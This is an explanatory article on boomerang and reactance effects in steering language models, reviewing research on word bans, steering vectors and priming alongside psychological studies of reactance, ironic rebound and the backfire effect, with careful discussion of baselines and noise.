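# Reactance and boomerang effects when steering language model behavior

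## What is a boomerang effect in a language model, and how can one be shown?

Telling a language model not to use a word sometimes makes it more likely to use that word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 2,500 questions with one-word answers. Rana asked each question once on its own and once with a sentence forbidding the expected answer. For about one question in six, the added sentence raised the probability of the forbidden word by some amount, however small.

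A boomerang effect, or backfire, occurs when an intervention moves a model's behavior further from the intended aim than it would be with no intervention. The effect matters to anyone who builds on a language model, because controlling one mostly means pushing its behavior in some direction and trusting that it goes that way. Showing a backfire takes some care, because a model's output varies from run to run and an instruction can fail badly without backfiring.

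### How a model produces text, and how people steer it

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. If the vocabulary held only "all", "the", "your" and "that", with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, their probabilities would be 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. The program usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers, so a claim about what a model does is a claim about a rate or a probability.

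People steer this process in four main ways. The simplest is the prompt, the text that the model continues. Developers also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's words without showing the instructions to the user. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long. Both kinds of prompt shift the probabilities only because the model takes the added text into account at every step. They don't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

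Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A developer collects prompts and desired answers, then resumes training on them. At each token, the training procedure measures the probability the model gave the right continuation and adjusts the weights to raise it. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions, and later to train narrower behaviors.

Preference training also changes the weights, but it uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. For example, a refusal to explain how to embezzle money might be marked as better than instructions for doing it. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common form of preference training.

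A steering vector changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe a popular way to make one. The researcher takes many questions, each with one answer that shows a trait and one that does not, and records the activations at a chosen layer for both answers. Subtracting the activations for the answer without the trait from those for the answer with it, then averaging over all the questions, gives the steering vector v. While the model runs, the researcher adds λv to the activations at that layer, where λ sets the strength and a negative λ should weaken the trait.

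*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that prompts work better overall than steering vectors. On Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the score for prompting stayed near 3.0 from the broadest targets to the most specific, while the best vector method's score fell from 2.94 to 1.72.

### Measuring the effect

The effect of any of these interventions is the behavior with it minus the behavior without it. We can count a change as positive when it goes toward the aim, whether the aim is to increase the behavior or reduce it.

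Suppose a developer adds an instruction to stop a chatbot from endorsing users' false claims. Apart from plain success, the instruction can have four outcomes. The figures here are invented.

| Outcome | False claims endorsed | True claims endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 50% | 95% |
| Success | 10% | 95% |
| No effect | 50% | 95% |
| Weak effect | 45% | 95% |
| Overcorrection | 5% | 60% |
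| Reversal | 65% | 95% |

Overcorrection is a change in the intended direction that goes too far or spreads to cases where it does harm. Here the chatbot has stopped endorsing false claims but now also disputes many true ones. That may be worse for users than no instruction, but the targeted behavior still moved in the intended direction. It moved the wrong way only in the last row, so only that row is a boomerang effect. The distinction matters because a developer who sees overcorrection can try a milder instruction, whereas a milder version of an instruction that backfires may just backfire less.

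The most common error in identifying a boomerang effect is mistaking a weak effect for a reversal. A ban on a word backfires only if the model uses the word more often with the ban than without it. If a model uses a banned word in 40% of its answers but would have used it in 90% without the ban, the ban removed more than half of the cases. In Rana's data, the model still gave the forbidden word in 44% of its answers to the 903 questions whose expected answer had a probability of at least 80% without the ban. But the average of Rana's figures for these questions shows that the ban lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points.

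*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, decided which of two zones to evacuate first in a wildfire. With no hint, it picked a public-housing zone over a wealthy one 86% of the time. When the prompt included a sentence reporting a survey in which people preferred to save the public-housing residents, that share fell to 67%, the opposite of the intended effect. The matching sentence in favor of the wealthy zone worked as intended, raising that zone's share from 14% to 48%.

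### What to compare with

A boomerang effect is measured against the model's behavior without the intervention, but this baseline can be ambiguous. A prompt that forbids a word also names it, so it differs in two ways from a prompt that never mentions the word. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, separated these differences by comparing prompts that never raised a concept, mentioned it or forbade it. They used probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. The probes detected a forbidden concept far more readily than one the prompt had never raised, but plain mention had much the same result, so the effect of naming a concept can look like a rebound. At the last token, mention left a stronger trace than the ban in the middle and later layers.

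The right baseline depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to add a ban should compare the prompt with and without it. A researcher who wants to know whether a ban has any effect beyond naming the banned thing also needs the mention condition. Testing an irrelevant sentence of similar form helps too, since any added text may shift the probabilities a little.

Some published measures use a baseline that fits neither purpose. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models for ironic rebound, the return of a word or thought that someone is trying to suppress. One of its measures compares the word's probability after a ban with its probability after matched text without the ban, as the definition requires. The other takes its baseline from prompts that contain the ban followed by the longest stretches of distracting text, on the assumption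 that the ban no longer has an effect by then. A positive score on this second measure shows that the word is more likely soon after the ban than long after it, which could be true even if the ban lowered the probability at both points.

### Ruling out noise

Because models draw their tokens at random, two identical experiments give different rates. Blandfort and colleagues measured this variation by running every baseline twice without changes. Choice rates drifted by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on average, depending on the test, whereas their short cues moved the rates by 12 to 18 points. Because the drift was much smaller than the effects of the cues, they could count reversals with some confidence. Of the statistically significant effects, 17.7% were in the opposite direction to the cue on a test about whose lives to save, 10.5% on BBQ, a test of social bias, and 0.2% on a set of everyday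 dilemmas. The share of all cues that backfired is smaller, since these percentages include only significant effects.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because some questions are harder than others and subtracting the scores removes that source of variation. The same method works for comparing one model with and without an intervention. Miller also advises drawing several answers to each question, or reading the token probabilities directly where they are available. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A reversal of two or three points may therefore be noise even if its reported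 error bar is small.

Testing an intervention at several strengths gives firmer evidence of a boomerang effect than a single comparison. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) uses this kind of test on vectors that reduce the behavior they are meant to increase. A vector counts as inverted only if the change is large enough and the behavior falls consistently as the steering strength λ rises. Random noise rarely produces this pattern.

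### Averages and hand-picked failures

An intervention can work on average and still backfire on many inputs. For example, if a steering vector shifts 60 of 100 inputs by +1.0 and the other 40 by −0.6, the mean shift is (60 × 1.0 − 40 × 0.6) / 100 = +0.36, even though 40 inputs moved the wrong way. The mean is the right measure of whether the vector helps overall, but it is no use to a person whose request is among the 40.

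Tan and colleagues found this pattern in practice. For each input, they measured the behavior at seven values of λ and fitted a line to the results. An input is anti-steerable if the slope is negative, meaning that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. In several of their 40 datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Earlier studies had mostly reported aggregates and had not examined how the effect varied across inputs.

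Averaging over many questions can hide large, opposite effects of a prompt's wording. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 198 hard science questions, 100 times each, beginning either with "Please" or with "I order you". Across all the questions the two wordings did not differ significantly, but one wording beat the other by 61 points on one question and lost to it by 63 on another. Neither wording is a no-intervention baseline, so these differences are not boomerang effects.

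Looking at individual cases instead leads to the opposite error, seeing a boomerang effect where there is none. Suppose a ban on a word has no effect, and the word's measured rate varies slightly by chance between the conditions with and without the ban. Someone who selects the inputs where the word appeared most under the ban will partly be selecting inputs where its rate happened to rise, so the ban will seem to have raised it. Psychologists call this regression to the mean. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* (Yu and Chen, 2015) explains that extreme values at one measurement tend to be closer to the average at the next.

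Selecting cases this way can mislead even when the measurements are precise. Rana labeled a question a failure if the forbidden word was the model's most likely answer under the ban. In the 1,004 questions where the word initially had a probability below 20%, the ban raised that probability by an average of 41 percentage points in the 62 failures and lowered it by an average of 2 points in the 942 successes. The average change across all these questions was about one point or less, so looking only at the failures would greatly exaggerate how much bans on unlikely words backfire.

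The definition of failure very nearly accounts for the change of sign, because a word that starts below 20% can hardly become the most likely answer without rising. Rana disagrees, conceding only that the definition builds in part of the gap between the groups. But the definition does not explain why a word rose this far on 62 questions. Rana reports median numerical noise of 0.3 points, far too little to lift so many words so high, so the ban, or at least the added sentence, did move the probabilities the wrong way on those questions. Large reversals therefore occur, but in a small minority of cases. To find out which cases, a researcher should sort the inputs by something fixed in advance, such as topic, or pick suspected cases from one set of answers and test them on a fresh set.

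### Reactance as one explanation

A reversal can be measured, and reactance is one possible explanation for it. In people, psychological reactance is a motivation to restore a freedom that seems threatened. Researchers distinguish between the two even when studying people. For example, Zhao and Fink's *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages* defines a boomerang effect by the direction in which a belief, attitude or behavior moves, then separately tests whether reactance accounts for it.

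A boomerang effect in a language model may have causes other than reactance. Naming a forbidden word may prime the model to produce it, training may have taught a correction that overshoots, the prompt may bring out an opposite character, or a steering vector may point the wrong way. If priming is the cause, the effect should appear whenever a prompt names the word, even without forbidding it. If the steering vector is the cause, the effect should appear even when the prompt contains no instruction to resist. If something like reactance is the cause, the effect should grow as the wording becomes more controlling, even when the request stays the same.

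## What did psychologists find about people who do the opposite?

Psychologists have studied at least three ways people end up doing the opposite of what someone wants: reactance to a threatened freedom, ironic rebound of a suppressed thought, and the backfire effect. Political psychologists use "backfire effect" to mean that a factual correction strengthens the belief it contradicts. All three became known through striking experiments, but later research suggests outright reversals are usually smaller or rarer than those experiments imply.

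### Reactance

In *Communication and Persuasion* (1953), an early book on how messages change attitudes, Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley thought a message was more likely to boomerang if, for example, it combined weak arguments with a source the audience disliked, or if its position was too far from the audience's own. Neither case requires a threat to anyone's freedom. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) also found a boomerang effect without such a threat. They told households how much energy their neighbors used on average, and those that had been using less than the average began to use more, apparently because the figure gave them a norm to move toward.

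In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), Jack Brehm proposed that people have a motive, called reactance, to restore a freedom that is threatened or removed. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory in four steps. First, a person has a freedom, something they know they can do and feel capable of doing. Then a ban, a request or some other pressure threatens or removes it. This arouses reactance, and the person finally tries to restore the freedom, most directly by doing the forbidden thing. For example, Engs and Hanson reported in 1989 that underage college students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21.

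People can also restore a freedom indirectly, such as by encouraging others to do what they cannot, or they may just become hostile toward whoever threatened it. A boomerang effect is therefore only one possible result of reactance. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, add that reactance works against whatever makes a message persuasive, such as good arguments or an expert source. They expected it to weaken a message's effect more often than reverse it.

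Their own experiment is a classic demonstration of a reversal. They recruited 99 female students at Duke University and kept 90 in the analysis. Each student rated her agreement with 15 statements on 31-point scales. The experimenters then told her that she would write five short essays, and that another student would decide which side they would both argue but might ask for her preference first. The experimenters actually wrote the other student's notes, and the first note always assigned the side the participant already favored. The topic was whether to end federal aid to church-run schools.

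One group received a polite note that said, "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you." The other two groups received an order that said, "I've decided we will both agree with this." (For students who disagreed with the statement, the notes said "disagree.") One of the groups that received the order expected to choose freely on the remaining four essays, while the other expected a note for every essay. All the students rated the statement again before they started writing. In the table, a positive change is a move further toward the side the student already favored.

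| Note | Average change in attitude | Share who moved away from their own side |
|---|---|---|
| Polite request | +1.37 | 30% |
| Order, first essay only | −0.27 | 43% |
| Order, with more expected | −4.17 | 63% |

The students who expected more orders moved about four points away from an opinion they had held minutes earlier. The gap between them and the students who received a polite request was about one standard deviation (d = 1.0). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, and psychologists often call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The gap between the polite request and the single order was not statistically significant.

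Both groups under orders read the same note, so its wording cannot explain why only one of them moved so far. Dislike of the sender probably doesn't explain it either, because all three groups rated her about equally likable and competent. Regression to the mean would have made every group seem to drift away from its first answers, but the group with a single order barely moved. However, the experiment had no group without a note, and each group had only 30 students. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people chose between sets of pictures, and expecting further orders made no significant difference.

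Early researchers inferred reactance from its supposed results, such as boomerang effects, which made it hard to test whether reactance had caused them. Brehm thought that nobody could measure the state directly. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen disagreed, and in 2005 they compared four ways of modeling it, using messages that urged people to floss or to drink less. In the model that fit best, reactance is a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message, so intertwined that their effects on persuasion can't be separated. Researchers usually measure the anger with four questions. They measure the thoughts by having coders rate what people wrote or by asking people to rate their own thinking.

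Once researchers could measure reactance, they could test which messages provoke it. Most of this work compares forceful wording ("must", "ought") with milder wording ("perhaps", "maybe"). Pennebaker and Sanders had already made a similar comparison in 1976 by posting signs in campus restrooms. Some signs read "Do not write on these walls under any circumstances!" and others "Please don't write on these walls." Two weeks later, there was much less graffiti in the restrooms with the polite sign. This doesn't show that the forceful sign led to more graffiti than having no sign at all.

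Li and Shi's *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Forceful wording correlated with reactance at .20 (a d of about 0.4). The correlation was .21 for anger alone and .17 for negative thoughts. Whether a message stressed the gains from following advice or the losses from ignoring it made almost no difference (−.02). Anger (−.23) and negative thoughts (−.18) both correlated negatively with persuasion.

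*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found broadly the same pattern, although results varied widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but relatively weak. The number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so adding another "must" or exclamation point does not necessarily provoke a stronger reaction.

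Forceful wording may reduce persuasion only slightly by making people angry. Multiplying the correlation between forceful wording and anger (.21) by the correlation between anger and persuasion (−.23) gives a rough estimate of −.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. This estimate assumes that anger makes people harder to persuade, but people who already disagree with a message may simply be angrier about it. In *Ditch the directives*, a press release about Li and Shi's study, Hong Kong Baptist University claimed that forceful language drives audiences to do "the exact opposite" of what they are told. The correlations show only that angrier people are less persuaded, not that they do the opposite.

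### Ironic rebound

Research on ironic rebound began when Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, asked 34 students to speak their thoughts aloud for two five-minute periods. Half tried not to think of a white bear in the first period, then tried to think of one in the second. The other half did the same tasks in reverse order. All the students rang a bell whenever a white bear came to mind.

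None of the students could keep the bear out of mind for long. While trying to avoid the thought, they mentioned the bear or rang the bell about seven times on average, compared with 19 times while trying to think of it. More surprisingly, students who began by suppressing the thought had it about 22 times in five minutes once they stopped, compared with about 16 times for students who thought about the bear from the start. The difference is equivalent to an effect size (d) of about 0.8.

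A second experiment found the same pattern, with averages of 34 and 15. Another group, told to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the white bear came to mind, later averaged 21. Wegner and colleagues had predicted this from their explanation of the rebound. Someone trying not to think of a bear turns to a light switch, then a table, then plans for lunch, and each distraction becomes linked with the bear and later serves as a reminder of it. Using a single distraction leaves fewer reminders.

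Wegner and colleagues also considered whether reactance could explain the rebound. Instructions to avoid a thought and instructions to think it both restrict a person's freedom. If reactance were the cause, students who first had to think of the bear should later have been unusually good at avoiding it. They were not, so reactance could not fully account for the results.

In *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), Wegner proposed that controlling one's thoughts involves two processes. An operating process makes an effortful search for thoughts that fit the goal, which in suppression means anything except the bear. A monitoring process searches automatically, with little effort, for thoughts that conflict with the goal, to detect when more distraction is needed. This search keeps the unwanted thought slightly active. Normally the operating process has the larger effect and suppression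 works. Mental load, such as stress, time pressure or a number to remember, weakens the operating process but not the monitoring process, so the unwanted thought comes to mind more easily.

Several experiments fit this theory. In Wegner and Erber's *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts* (1992), people responded to prompts with the first word that came to mind while either suppressing a word, such as "house", or concentrating on it. Under time pressure, they gave that word in response to related prompts, such as "home", more often when suppressing it than when concentrating on it. *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993) describes an experiment in which people recalled a happy or sad event while trying to improve or worsen their mood. They succeeded unless they also had to rehearse a nine-digit number, in which case their reported mood moved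 in the opposite direction.

The effect extends to movement. Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, describes people trying to keep a hand-held weight on a string from swinging in a particular direction. It often swung that way, even more so when they had to count backward from 1,000 by threes. But Wegner cautions that successful control is far more common than ironic error, that ironic effects are often small, and that experimenters often need artificial mental loads to produce them.

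*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) pooled 31 studies to test the theory. Without additional load, people suppressing a thought had it much less than people concentrating on it (d = −1.38). Under load, suppressors had the thought somewhat more (d = +0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.61). The later rebound was smaller (d = +0.19) and was no longer distinguishable from zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. An earlier meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001), had found a small to moderate rebound.

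These figures are hard to interpret because of the baseline. Wang and colleagues included only studies whose comparison group deliberately concentrated on the thought, and left out comparisons with people who could think about anything. The figure of −1.38 therefore shows that, as expected, people think of a bear less when they try to avoid it than when they try to think of it. It does not show that suppression works better than doing nothing. The figure of +0.34 is ambiguous too, because load also makes it harder to concentrate, so the gap may arise partly because the comparison group thinks of the bear less than it intends to. A test for a boomerang effect needs a group without instructions. The mood experiment had one, but many suppression studies did not.

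### The backfire effect

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the backfire effect famous with *When Corrections Fail* (2010). Participants read mock news articles, some of which corrected a misleading claim. In one article, the correction was that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion in 2003. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had such weapons than conservatives who read the article without it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue against unwelcome information in their heads, and in doing so think of so many reasons for their original view that they end up holding it more firmly.

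This explanation resembles reactance, since both involve arguing against a message. But the backfire effect does not require people to feel that their freedom is threatened. A polite correction that demands nothing can still contradict something the reader wants to believe.

Later researchers struggled to reproduce the effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants. They chose politically divisive issues, where a backfire should be most likely, and found no correction that reliably produced one. Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter to test corrections of false claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 presidential campaign. The corrections made even Trump supporters' beliefs more accurate but did little to change what people thought of him.

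Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) found a similar result for messages about the scientific consensus on climate change. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, they concluded that these messages may provoke reactance in conservatives, but found no evidence across studies that they backfire, so people can apparently resent a message without moving away from it.

The replications suggest that correcting a false claim is likely to help, even among people who would rather not believe the correction. They don't rule out backfires, because some people may move toward the false claim even when the average moves away from it, and an unusual topic or audience might reverse the average effect.

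### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations predict reversals under different conditions, so researchers can test them against one another in people and, with some adaptation, in language models.

| Explanation | A reversal should be more likely when | It should be less likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | The person feels free to choose and the message is forceful | The message offers a choice or comes from a source the person accepts |
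| Ironic rebound | The instruction names the forbidden thing and the person is under mental load | The person has spare attention or a single alternative to focus on |
| Backfire effect | The message contradicts a belief the person already holds strongly | The person has no stake in the belief |

Reactance depends on whether a person thinks a decision is theirs to make. Someone who never thought they had a choice has no freedom to restore, so even a harsh order should produce little reactance. *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (2015) reports an online experiment with 814 people in which threats to freedom increased reactance and offering a choice reduced it, especially when the threat was high.

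The source should matter as well. Worchel, Arnold and colleagues (1975) found that censoring a message usually made people want to hear it more and moved their attitudes toward it, except when an attractive expert censored a message the audience already disagreed with. In that case, people wanted to hear it less and their attitudes did not change. The theory of ironic processes does not predict this difference, because a forbidden thought comes to mind just as easily after a polite request from an expert as after an order from a stranger.

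An experimenter can separate reactance from ironic rebound by varying how forceful an instruction is and whether it names the forbidden thing. "You must write about brown bears and nothing else" is forceful but doesn't mention white bears. If people respond by writing about other things, reactance is the better explanation. "If you don't mind, try not to think of a white bear" is polite but names the forbidden thing. Ironic rebound is the better explanation if this instruction brings white bears to mind, especially in people who are also memorizing a number. Neither instruction contradicts a factual belief, so neither should produce the backfire effect. Testing for the backfire effect requires giving a correction both to people who already believe the false claim and to people who don't.

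## Does telling a model not to say something make it say it?

In most tests that include a comparison without the ban, forbidding a word or topic makes a model use it less, often much less. On a minority of prompts, the ban makes the model use the word much more, typically where the model was unlikely to use it anyway. Even when a ban keeps a word out of the text, related ideas can still appear.

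### How often a banned word appears

Rana provides the most detailed evidence on single words, measuring two probabilities for each of the 2,500 questions. P0 is the probability that the model answers with the target word when nothing forbids it, which Rana calls the semantic pressure toward the word. P1 is the probability of the same word when the prompt also says not to use it. P0 − P1 is how much the ban lowers the probability, so a negative difference is a boomerang effect.

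The questions included idioms to complete ("Spill the ___"), facts, common sense and surreal scenes. Rana sampled 16 answers to each question under the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted how many contained the forbidden word.

| P0 | Questions | Answers containing the banned word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
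| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

A logistic curve fits the averages of these results well, but predicts the results for individual questions poorly: p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P0). Here p is the chance that an answer breaks the ban, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The curve gives 5% when P0 is 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 1. So even if the model would otherwise always use a word, a ban removes it from more than half of the answers.

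Bans probably fail less often in ordinary use. Each of these questions had one clear best answer, and the model had to reply with exactly one word. When the ban ruled out the best answer, the model could only break the ban or give a worse answer.

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using the closely related words listed on the card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open models. Without the list, only 34% of the descriptions by Gemma-3-4B happened to avoid all the forbidden words. With the list, 91% did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b improved from 25% to 72% with its reasoning turned off, and reached 97% when it could reason before answering. The bans mostly worked, even though they covered words that the models were very likely to use.

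### How often the ban itself raises the probability

A banned word can appear because the ban was too weak or because the ban made the word more likely. Rana found 624 questions on which the banned word was still the model's most likely answer. In 40% of these, the ban had lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not by enough. In another 33%, it had made little difference. It had raised the probability in only 27% (170 questions).

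The ban also raised the probability in 13% of the 1,876 successes, or about 240 questions. Most of the increases were therefore too small to make the banned word the model's top answer. The definition of failure accounts for part of the difference between 27% and 13%.

Setting the averages for unlikely words, given earlier, beside those for likely words shows where bans help.

| P0 | Outcome under the ban | Questions | Average P0 − P1 |
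|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Success | 942 | 0.02 |
| Below 0.2 | Failure | 62 | −0.41 |
| 0.8 or more | Success | 465 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 or more | Failure | 438 | 0.19 |

For unlikely words, the average drop in probability is (942 × 0.02 − 62 × 0.41) / 1,004, or about −0.007. This means the ban raised the probability by roughly 0.7 percentage points, though rounding in the published figures means the true value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2. For likely words, the average drop is (465 × 0.90 + 438 × 0.19) / 903, or about 0.56. Banning an unlikely word can lower its probability only slightly, because it is already close to zero, so the few large increases are enough to cancel the benefit.

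The way Rana chose the questions may explain why some unlikely words rose so far. Rana kept a question only if a separate language model, which had not been shown the target word, gave that word as its best answer. A low P0 therefore often means that Qwen was about to miss a good answer, and the ban may have worked as a hint by naming it. Rana did not test bans on arbitrary words, such as "trombone" in a question about geography, and large reversals may be rarer there.

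The experiment also had no condition that mentioned the word without forbidding it, so it cannot show whether the prohibition or the word itself caused the increases.

### Priming by the forbidden word

The simplest explanation for these reversals is priming, in which a word in the prompt becomes more likely in the output whether or not the prompt forbids it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found this effect, which it calls contextual entrainment, in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. For example, putting the random word "Promotion" before a question about the color of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer.

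The words typically started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and including them in the prompt could multiply these by 10 to 100. But a word that rises a hundredfold from 0.001% still has only a 0.1% probability, so priming will often leave the answer unchanged. The effect was stronger for false statements, such as "Japan is in Africa", than for true ones.

Larger models are less prone to some kinds of priming but can be more prone to others. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tested whole sentences on 26 models and found that the effect shrank as models grew. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found the same for meaningful text but the opposite for arbitrary words. The largest models in that study were four times as resistant to false claims as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying irrelevant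 words. They had at most 13 billion parameters (weights) and came from older families, so the trend may not hold for current models.

None of these experiments included a ban. If bans cause ironic rebound beyond the effect of priming, a forbidden concept should be more active in the model than one the prompt merely mentions. Ramnauth and Scassellati's probes generally showed the opposite, which suggests that naming a concept activates it and forbidding it then partly reverses this.

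Ramnauth and Scassellati also found that Llama-3.1-8B mentioned a concept in 10% of answers when the prompt never raised it, 48% when the prompt asked for it and 0% when the prompt forbade it. The 0% may be partly an artifact, because they excluded answers that broke the ban from their analysis of bans. The remaining answers were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that never raised it (d = 0.23). For example, when told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

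A similar ordering appears inside Anthropic's Claude models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) had the models copy out a sentence while told either to think or not to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The word's internal representation was weaker under "don't think" than under "think", but in most models it was still stronger than those of other unrelated words. In Claude Opus 4.1, it faded to the baseline by the final layer, where it could no longer affect the output.

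One result does resemble ironic rebound. Researchers sometimes create training data by showing a model a question and its answer, then asking it to write the reasoning that connects them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make this reasoning depend less on the answer by telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end. This instruction made the reasoning share fewer words with the answer but depend on it more.

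Peng and colleagues measured dependence as the average of H(next token without the answer) − H(next token with the answer), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A large difference means seeing the answer makes the next token much easier to predict. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as Wegner proposed for people. But they had told the model to withhold the answer, not to ignore it, so it may have followed the instruction as written even though the result went against their aim.

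### Does distraction bring the word back?

In people, mental load can make a suppressed thought come to mind more often. Mann and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models, using distracting text as the load. Their dataset, ReboundBench, contains about 5,000 prompts that set a topic, forbid a related word and then continue with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. One prompt asks for text about farm animals, forbids "sheep" and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. This distractor is semantic because it stays on the topic. Other distractors are grammatical filler or repetition of the surrounding text.

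Their main score is the base-2 logarithm of the word's probability after a given distractor, minus the average of this logarithm after the longest distractors. A score of one bit means the word is twice as likely as after the longest distractors. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the positive scores averaged about 2.8 bits across distractor lengths for semantic distractors, 2.6 for filler and 0.3 for repetition. Mann and colleagues conclude that semantic distractors cause the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest, but in Bloom-560M and Qwen3-14B, repetition scored about as high as semantic text.

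A baseline that also contains the ban cannot establish a boomerang effect. Suppose a ban halves the probability of "sheep" at every distance from the ban. Just after the ban, the probability is 0.5% instead of 1%. After 1,000 tokens about something else, it is 0.005% instead of 0.01%. The ban has worked at both points, yet the score is log₂(0.5 / 0.005), or 6.6 bits of apparent rebound.

The pattern over time doesn't match the human theory either. With one exception, the score fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractors. If more text meant more mental load, the rebound should have grown. A simpler explanation is that a word becomes less likely the further back it was last mentioned.

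The other measure that Mann and colleagues define, the suppression score, does have a suitable baseline:

S = average of [log p(word, no ban) − log p(word, ban)]

A negative S would show a boomerang effect, but S is positive in the "sheep" example. The paper reports no values for S, so its conclusion that models become more likely to use a forbidden word lacks the necessary comparison.

GPT-OSS-20B was the clear outlier on the main score. It showed almost no rebound, with about 0.1 bits or less for semantic distractors and repetition, and 0.15 bits for filler. Mann and colleagues suspect this is due to its training on more synthetic data or its architecture. A low score could mean either that the model obeyed the ban better or that the word's probability changed less with distance. The Taboo results suggest that the model complies well, at least when it can reason before it answers.

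### What happens inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running set of activations called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this stream into a score for each possible next token.

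Rana used the logit lens, which applies this final conversion after each layer to estimate what the model would answer if it stopped there. The target word had almost no probability until about layer 22. Among questions with a P0 of at least 0.8, the word's final probability without the ban was nearly the same for failures (94%) and successes (93%). With the ban, it was still 86% for failures but fell to 22% for successes. This difference appeared only in the last six layers.

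At layer 27, the feed-forward network added 12.4 to the banned word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. If all other words' scores stayed the same, the feed-forward difference would make the banned word's odds about 16 times higher in failures. These measurements show where the failure occurs, but not why the ban has much less effect on some questions than on others.

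To test cause and effect, Rana reran prompts with the ban and, after one layer at a time, replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from the run without the ban. Replacing it after any one layer from 0 to 17 made almost no difference. When the ban had worked, replacing it after layer 26 raised the banned word's probability by 24 points, which undid much of the ban's effect. When the ban had failed, replacing it after layer 24 lowered the probability by 15 points, so the ban had changed these activations in a way that made the word more likely.

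That last result may not describe a typical failure. Rana spread this sample over all levels of P0, whereas 438 of the 624 failures in the full dataset had a P0 of at least 0.8. The sample therefore overrepresents failures on unlikely words, where the ban usually raised the probability.

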